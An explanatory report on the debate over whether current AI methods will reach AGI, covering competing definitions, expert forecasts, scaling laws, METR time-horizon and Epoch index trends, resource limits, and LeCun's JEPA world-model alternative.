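# The dispute over whether current AI methods lead to AGI, and what experts agree on

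## What the two sides disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and they disagree about whether current methods will produce it. In this report, proponents are those who expect AGI within about a decade, mainly from extensions of current methods. Some of them expect it within a few years. Sceptics are those who hold that current methods lack a capability AGI needs, such as a model of how the world works, the ability to form concepts, or a way of learning from experience. Some sceptics nevertheless do not think AGI is far off.

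### How developers build a current system

The leading systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections, called weights, determine what the network does with its input. Developers set the weights by training the network, not by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training in some detail.

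The first and broadest stage is pretraining. Developers show the network billions or trillions of examples and have it predict what comes next. For a large language model (LLM), the examples are mostly text. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, so a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the error. This cycle repeats for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns grammar, facts and more abstract regularities because they help it predict.

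Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then train it on examples of the behaviour they want, and after that by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's good attempts. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from checking that the answer is right or that the code passes its tests. While pretraining favours resemblance to what people have written, reinforcement learning with checkable answers favours success, including by methods that nobody wrote down. "It only predicts the next word" therefore describes how an LLM's training begins and how it produces output, but does not cover everything its training selects for.

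Developers can also have a system use more computation when it answers a question. A "reasoning system" does this by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. A system without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean.

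The last ingredient is scaffolding, ordinary software around the model that gives it a memory, a web browser, a computer to operate, and a loop in which to plan, act and look at the result. A model with scaffolding is called an agent. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and developers update it by training it further and connecting it to databases of recent facts.

Before 2025, performance gains came largely from pretraining bigger models with more data and computing power. Bengio and colleagues report that gains have since come increasingly from later training stages and from computation done when the model is used.

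### Three readings of "current methods"

That shift has made the phrase "current methods" ambiguous. The narrow reading is scaling up LLMs with more data, more computation and bigger networks. The toolkit reading covers everything described above, including reinforcement learning, reasoning steps, tools and agents. The open-ended reading adds whatever laboratories will build on top of the toolkit through ordinary engineering. When a speaker does not specify, it is sensible to assume the toolkit reading.

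The same claim can be false on the narrow reading and true on the open-ended one. Imagine a forecaster who said in 2022 that current methods would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so, solving five of the six problems. But these were reasoning systems, which had learned to work through long chains of thought, and not simply larger copies of the LLMs of 2022. If the forecaster meant that laboratories would get there by building on what they had, the forecast came true. If the forecaster meant that size alone would do it, it did not. (Whether a large enough plain LLM could have won the medal is a separate matter, and nobody has run the experiment.)

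The two sides can also mean different things by "current methods". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found AMI Labs, said in a much-quoted remark at Davos in January 2026, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs" (Fortune, 2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes the opposing view that existing architectures will suffice if they are scaled up with enough data, tool use, retrieval and step-by-step reasoning, and improved incrementally along the way. Somebody could accept both statements, because LeCun's remark is about training LLMs, while the opposing view also counts these additions and improvements as current methods.

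*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers LLMs a dead end. His objection also applies to agents built around an LLM, since they still depend on it. In October 2026, he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world.

The open-ended reading is also hard to test. LeCun's proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, also learns by observation and prediction, though it predicts abstract representations of a scene instead of words or pixels. If a laboratory added such a component to its agents in 2028 and the result was AGI, proponents could call that an extension of current methods, while LeCun could call it the new paradigm he had been asking for. Defenders of the open-ended reading therefore need to specify what would fall outside it, because otherwise it fits every outcome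 and predicts nothing.

### What would count as AGI

The term AGI is also ambiguous. Most of the forecasts that people quote use one of five definitions. Two of these, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL), come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The third comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel whose organisers published their wording in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports the fourth, from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The fifth is the "superhuman AI researcher", a milestone that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,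 2026) uses in forecasts for the AI Futures Project.

| Term | What AI must be able to do | Physical work | What else it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Included | Whether anyone adopts the machines |
| FAOL | Every occupation, in full | Included | Whether anyone adopts the machines |
| LEAP's AGI | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Excluded | Systems that a laboratory keeps to itself; up to a tenth of the tasks |
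| Hassabis's AGI | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Not mentioned | Cost; a pass mark |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace the best human AI researchers | Excluded | Every other occupation |

The definitions differ most over physical work. HLMI and FAOL include a plumber's job, the LEAP definition excludes it, and it is irrelevant to whether AI can do AI research. Hassabis's wording is less clear. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Hassabis's emphasis on cognitive tasks seems to leave out even locomotion. Someone who expects capable robots to arrive years after capable software could therefore give an early date for LEAP's AGI and a late one for HLMI.

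The definitions also differ on cost. Suppose a system does all desk work at expert level but cannot operate a robot and costs ten times as much as the people it would replace. It plausibly meets Hassabis's definition, but it fails LEAP's on price and HLMI on both price and physical work.

Sources define the survey terms differently. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, HLMI required machines only to carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a far lower bar than doing every task better than humans. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but ESPAI's question is whether machines could do every occupation, not whether employers use them.

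Lifland and colleagues use a deliberately narrow milestone, roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A system could reach it inside one laboratory and still be a mediocre lawyer. They track this milestone because they expect automated research to produce the remaining abilities quickly, a claim that is itself disputed. They call the broader target "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. They also describe it as the automation of all white-collar work, so "all tasks" should not be read as including manual work such as plumbing.

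Hassabis has proposed a test that is stricter than his definition and that almost every human would fail. A system trained only on what was known up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

All five definitions describe what a system can do. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. A machine trained in a vast number of skills could score well on the LEAP definition but badly on Chollet's measure. Several of the sceptics' arguments are really arguments for his kind of measure.

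### When the facts are agreed and the word is not

In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, posted that AI had already surpassed AGI in the common-sense meaning of the term. LeCun replied that the G in AGI is nonsense. They disagreed about whether the term refers to anything, not about what any system can do, so no experiment could settle the exchange.

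LeCun had already argued about this with Hassabis, who called him "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. The paper by Goldfeder and colleagues gives the reasoning behind LeCun's view. It argues that people are specialists in what evolution required of them, and that they seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their own blind spots. For example, ordinary chess programs play far better than Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. Hassabis objects that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can accept that a person may learn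 medicine or plumbing and that nobody learns everything. They still disagree about whether being able to learn anything in principle counts as general intelligence.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, also rejects claims that AGI has arrived, but for a factual reason. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that such claims mistake high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for real-world flexibility. Evidence about how systems cope with unfamiliar situations is relevant to this objection but not to LeCun's.

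### Four questions that public debate runs together

Once the terms are defined, four questions remain: whether current methods suffice for AGI, how many new ideas are needed if they don't, how soon AGI will come, and what its consequences will be.

An answer to one of these questions settles little about the others. The question of consequences is the easiest to separate. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. American factories, for example, took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Views about danger vary just as independently. Lifland and colleagues conclude from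 their forecast that an industry-wide pause is urgent. LeCun, by contrast, has "zero concerns" about human extinction and calls Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

Five prominent participants take the following positions on the other three questions. LeCun's October remarks come from *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), from the French outlet 24matins, covers what Google DeepMind still has to solve. Daniel Kokotajlo is one of Lifland's co-authors and the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research.

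| Person | Do current methods suffice? | What has to be added? | How soon? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | No (October 2026) | World models that learn physical cause and effect | "Several years if not a decade", perhaps much longer (2024) | IT之家; Sarma and colleagues |
| Marcus | No | More than deep learning alone (2022) | Denies that it is already here | Sarma and colleagues; Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
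| Hassabis | Not as they stand | Solutions to several technical limits | Two to three years (October 2026) | 24matins; Kanchwala |
| Amodei | Largely yes | AI that helps to build its own successors | Nobel-laureate level in several fields in one to two years (January 2026) | Sarma and colleagues |
| Kokotajlo | Enough to automate AI research | Whatever the automated researchers find | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (November 2026) | Lifland and colleagues |

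Predicted dates for AGI do not closely follow views about methods. In January 2026 Hassabis put human-level AGI five to ten years away. LeCun's 2024 estimate was close to that, although he warned that it could take much longer, and the two men were already on opposite sides of the public argument. Their estimates have since diverged mostly because Hassabis has shortened his. In April he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), and by October he was saying two to three years. He is also the clearest example of someone who thinks that problems remain but that AGI is near. Those two views are compatible only if a well-funded laboratory can find the missing pieces quickly.

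Kokotajlo's row shows another way to hold both views. He can concede that present architectures are not the final ones, provided they are good enough to discover their replacements. Some sceptics deny that they are, because they think a system without the missing capability could not invent the architecture that supplies it.

Three more researchers are relevant mainly for what they think current AI lacks. Chollet's definition of intelligence emphasizes the ability to learn new skills from little experience. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether systems that answer correctly have formed the abstract concepts a person would use or have found a shortcut. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wants systems that keep learning from the results of their own actions, which an LLM with fixed weights does not do.

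## The case that current methods will scale to AGI

Proponents argue that prediction error falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation, and that lower error brings new abilities. They add that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have produced further gains since 2024. If this trend continues for a few more years, they argue, AI systems will do work that takes skilled people months. The evidence that error falls predictably is far better than the evidence for the other claims, and most of the dispute is about what follows from it.

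### How prediction error falls

A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, training data and computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that error fell as a power law in all three, so each tenfold increase in an input divides the error by the same factor. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the network's width had little effect.

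Their practical advice held up less well. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times bigger but only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did roughly that. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their three methods of analysis was to fit this formula:

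L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra error from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited training data. A and B set how large these two extra errors are, while the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the curve to experiments.

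The 2022 exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Ten times the parameters therefore shrinks the part of the loss due to limited model size by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.2. Ten times the data shrinks the part due to limited data by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. Neither change affects E, the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. Kaplan and colleagues had got the proportion wrong partly because they used the same training schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

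The 2022 fit also contained an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The stated confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Refitting gave exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 and a floor of 1.82. The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Chinchilla used and the other two methods had recommended, whereas the faulty fit implied about 70.

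With the corrected numbers, Chinchilla's error is about 1.97. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would have an error of about 1.89, which closes more than half of the gap to the floor. Training it would take about a hundred times the computation, since training computation is roughly 6 × N × D. But the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a geometric mean) would rise from 13.9% to 15.2%, with a ceiling of 16.2%.

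Both descriptions are accurate, which may be one reason people get opposite impressions from the same curve. No accepted theory settles which description is more telling. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why this kind of error follows a power law at all. The main reason to expect the curve to continue is therefore that it has continued so far.

### From better prediction to new abilities

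The formula gives L, a model's average error over all tokens, but doesn't measure what the model can do. Most tokens are easy to predict, but a single step in a long proof may decide whether the argument works. A model that learns to get such steps right gains a valuable ability, though its average error may barely change. Another model could get the same reduction in error by guessing names and stock phrases better.

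Steady improvement can also look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row. A model with 90% accuracy per step finishes the task about 12% of the time, and one with 98% accuracy per step finishes it about 67% of the time. Someone who knew only the error curve could not have predicted when, or whether, the task would become feasible.

So the claim that lower error brings new abilities needs separate support. Some comes from Chinchilla, which did better than Gopher on practical tests as well as in prediction. Proponents also appeal to history, usually by citing Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation had repeatedly beaten methods that built in human knowledge. In chess, deep search defeated the world champion while many researchers were still trying to encode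 how grandmasters think. Two decades later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. Statistical learning also displaced hand-made models of the vocal tract in speech recognition and hand-designed descriptions of shapes in computer vision.

Sutton's examples are good evidence against the claim that a system must have human concepts built into it by hand. They are much weaker evidence that LLMs will reach AGI. He picked them after they had succeeded, and nobody keeps a matching list of methods that used a lot of computation and failed. The lesson also favours whichever general method makes the best use of computation, which might be a successor to the LLM. Sutton doubts that LLMs are that method, because they start from what people have written.

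### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws cover only pretraining. Much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and there is less evidence on how well these scale.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Success rates followed an S-shaped curve as training computation grew, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. With a stable training recipe, the researchers could predict the result of a very large run from the early part of its curve. However, different recipes levelled off at different success rates, so more computation does not make up for a poor recipe.

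The best-known pessimistic argument is Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared how quickly scores rose with computation in charts OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model. Raising a mathematics score from about 20% to about 80% took roughly 100 times more computation when the model was used. The same rise would have taken about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning computation. Ord estimated that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining computation, roughly the step between successive numbered GPT models, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning computation.

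A plausible reason for such poor returns is that a model in reinforcement learning may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction at every token. At first, reinforcement learning used so little of laboratories' computation that they could increase it tenfold at little expense. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase is very expensive. Computation at the time of use has a different drawback, because the expense recurs with every answer.

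Early results fitted this picture. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) noted that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps despite large increases in reinforcement learning.

Proponents reply that pretraining also looks very inefficient when measured by average error, yet it produced useful systems. They add that developers can train a new model on the best outputs of an earlier model's long reasoning, so that the new model reaches similar results with less computation. The best-known measure of progress on software tasks also hasn't shown the slowdown that Ord's argument implies. The length of task that models could do was doubling about every 135 days when ryan_greenblatt wrote, and the latest figure is about 110 days.

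That last reply is only partly convincing. The progress may have come from how much laboratories spent, and reinforcement learning works best on software. The research institute Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A fourth test, in which models had no external tools, showed no acceleration, although there was too little data from before reasoning models to be sure. Ord could therefore be right about most other work even if he is wrong about programming.

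### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same ones. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve of each model's success against the logarithm of human time. One can write the curve as

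P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. To see what this implies, take a horizon of 27 hours and suppose that k is 0.9. The model would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.8 hours, and 98% of the time only on tasks of about 21 minutes. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that an employer can hand over 27 hours of work and expect to get it back done.

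*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figures, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current 27. That is about 2.6 doublings away, so at the present rate a model would reach it in about nine and a half months, around September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours would follow in the autumn of 2028. The trend could steepen if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing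 about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

### What could break the extrapolation

The horizon estimates are imprecise, mainly because METR has few very long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them last eight hours or more, up from 14. A month later, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Many of the figures for how long people take on the long tasks were guesses. Measuring these times is expensive, since paying two specialists to attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks means paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work. Choices in the analysis also matter more as models' horizons approach the length of the longest tasks, and METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake had cut its recent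 estimates by up to 20%.

Errors in human task times have a limited effect on the forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. A systematic error in the times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. On an exponential trend, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons shifts the predicted date by little more than four months. The doubling time itself could be off if METR recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

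Equal multiples of human time are also not equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons look less impressive, but it doesn't account for the growth since March 2025, which was all above 30 minutes.

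The more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble work in general. METR's November update included some that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the results. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has estimated a doubling time for tasks that require good judgement.

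Data from inside companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how its researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. The tasks they completed about half the time were therefore far shorter than 27 hours.

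Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is even larger where reliability matters. Naam compared company data with time horizons inferred from general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available in September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes. Much of that ratio comes from the inference, because METR itself measured 27 hours at 50% success, and the figure at 80% would be considerably shorter. Even so, a thirtyfold gap is hard to dismiss. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict, and discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

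The table below shows how the wait for a 167-hour horizon, counted from November 2026, depends on these assumptions. The rows for 80% success use the illustrative curve above and the 12 minutes implied by Naam's figures.

| Starting point and rate | Months to 167 hours |
|---|---|
| 27 hours at 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 |
| The same, but the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 14 |
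| 27 hours, but doubling every 210 days, the long-run rate as of 2025 | 18 |
| 5.8 hours at 80% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 17.5 |
| 12 minutes at 80% success on real work, doubling every 3.6 months | 35 |

Even the last row gives a date in 2029. Slow growth on real work would invalidate the forecast, and a few months of data from one company are not enough to establish how fast that growth is.

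Cotra, who works at METR, suggests that agents might complete long projects by dividing them up, which would help the proponents' case. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but most year-long projects consist of many shorter pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage while others carried out the pieces, and the project's total length might no longer limit them. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task, but could work for a surprisingly large class of software.

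### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a second, broader measure. It combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and its score should rise along an S-curve as its capability exceeds that difficulty by more. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

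On this scale, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. Small differences mean little because Epoch updates its estimates when new results arrive. For example, it has published both 166 and 169 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

A single scale makes sense only if abilities rise together. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and it was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields. This supports the proponents' case because it suggests that gains are not confined to whatever a laboratory has trained for. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The correlation also covers only abilities that benchmarks test.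 Some tests that are trivial for people remain hard for AI, which makes it doubtful that one can mark a "human level" on the scale and predict when AI will reach it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection that also applies to METR's chart. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall require a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree represents the same change in temperature. No measure of AI capability has that property. Progress across the same models looks exponential when measured in hours and closer to linear when measured in index points, so the shape of the curve depends partly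 on the units. An extrapolation is safer when it predicts something concrete, such as which tasks a model will complete, than when it predicts "twice the capability".

### Data, power and money

All these trends depend on inputs that have grown very fast. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. Training a model on all of it once, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 46,000 times the computation used to train Chinchilla. Developers can go further by repeating text, adding images and video, or generating data with other models. Reinforcement learning can also generate new training material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt. A shortage would therefore matter most in fields without such checks,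 where progress is already hardest to measure.

No physical limit prevents supplying enough electricity for much larger training runs, but the power plants and grid connections take years to build. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest training runs could draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The low end of that range is the output of several large nuclear reactors.

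Money is probably the firmest limit on scaling. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate it would reach $10 billion around 2030, $100 billion around 2032 and $1 trillion around 2035. Using the models is also expensive. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. Cheaper chips and better algorithms get more out of each dollar, and large revenues could pay for several more tenfold increases, but spending cannot keep growing at this rate for much more than a decade. Proponents who expect AGI before 2030 don't need it to, but those who expect AGI in the mid-2030s need either revenues on the scale of a large national economy or progress that no longer depends on ever-larger budgets.

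## Whether language models learn a model of the world

Yann LeCun claims that LLMs lack a world model, meaning an internal representation of how a situation works, which a system can use to predict what would follow from an action. If predicting text cannot produce such a model, a bigger budget would improve LLMs without giving them one. LeCun also claims that a different architecture would acquire a world model, and that claim needs separate evidence.

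### LeCun's argument

He starts from the claim that text contains too little information about the physical world. In July 2026, Dina reports, he told an audience in Paris that a young child learns more just by looking around than even the largest chatbot can learn from everything written on the internet. In earlier talks he compared the amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves carry roughly one byte per second each, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes. An LLM trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each has received a similar amount, about 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, from text that would take a person thousands of lifetimes to read.

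However, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from data. Each moment of vision is nearly identical to the last, while people write down mostly what they think is worth recording. Children born blind receive far less data and still come to understand the world. A stronger version of the argument is that text leaves out common knowledge. People rarely write that a full cup spills when tilted, because every reader already knows it. But this argument applies only to text, and developers now train leading models on images as well.

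LeCun then argues that a system cannot learn the missing knowledge by predicting sensory data in full detail. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only tens or hundreds of thousands of them, but nobody can list every possible next second of video. If a network must output a single picture, and training penalises the squared error of each pixel, its best output is the average of all possible futures. A ball that might roll left or right becomes a faint smear on both sides. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes LeCun's conclusion that a generative model that "predicts every detail of the future" will fail.

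Later evidence has weakened this premise as a claim about feasibility. Generative video models avoid blurred predictions by sampling one plausible future instead of averaging them all. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that generates up to a minute of high-resolution video and improves with more training computation. LeCun can still object that this is a wasteful way to plan. A robot choosing how to grasp a cup has to compare many possible movements, and rendering the wallpaper behind the cup for each one does not help it choose.

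He therefore concludes that planning requires prediction in an abstract representation that keeps only what matters for the decision. In his view, LLMs do nothing like this and "can't predict the consequences of their actions".

### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The notes *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022) summarise the design from his position paper of the same name. It uses two encoders, networks that each turn an input into a list of numbers. One encodes what the system has observed, and the other encodes what the system is meant to predict, such as a later frame of a video. A predictor then estimates the second list from the first. The two encoders may differ, for example when one handles video and the other sound, but in many systems they are the same network.

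Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, give a simple version for controlling a robot. Write z(t) for the encoded image at time t and a(t) for the action taken then. The predictor produces an estimate ẑ(t+1) from z(t) and a(t), and training minimises

loss = |ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)|² + λR

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations. It doesn't include pixels, so the encoder doesn't have to represent the wallpaper.

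It can also ignore everything else. If the encoder turns every image into a row of zeros, the predictor can output zeros too, and the first term is exactly zero even though the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA aims to prevent it. Some teams freeze an encoder trained earlier on another task. Others let the second encoder follow the first one slowly and block the training signal from reaching it directly. Maes and colleagues use the term R, which grows when the representations of different images fail to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, and λ sets its weight.

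Even when collapse is prevented, the encoder may lose very important details, such as whether a screw is loose, because the first term rewards it for dropping whatever is hard to predict.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tests many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the one whose predicted end state is closest to the goal. It carries out the first few actions, observes the result, and plans again.

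### What JEPA systems have achieved

The best-known result comes from Meta, where LeCun then worked. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model pretrained on over a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, given a picture of the goal. It had not been trained on those tasks or on data from those laboratories. The small amount of robot data it needed supports LeCun's view that most physical knowledge can come from watching.

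LeWorldModel is far smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. It was also tested on small tasks: pushing a block, moving a cube with a simulated arm, crossing two rooms and steering a two-jointed arm. It was competitive with systems built on large pretrained encoders and planned up to 48 times faster. Other researchers have extended the design to policies that output robot actions directly (*LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) and to driving (*AD-E2E-JEPA*, 2026).

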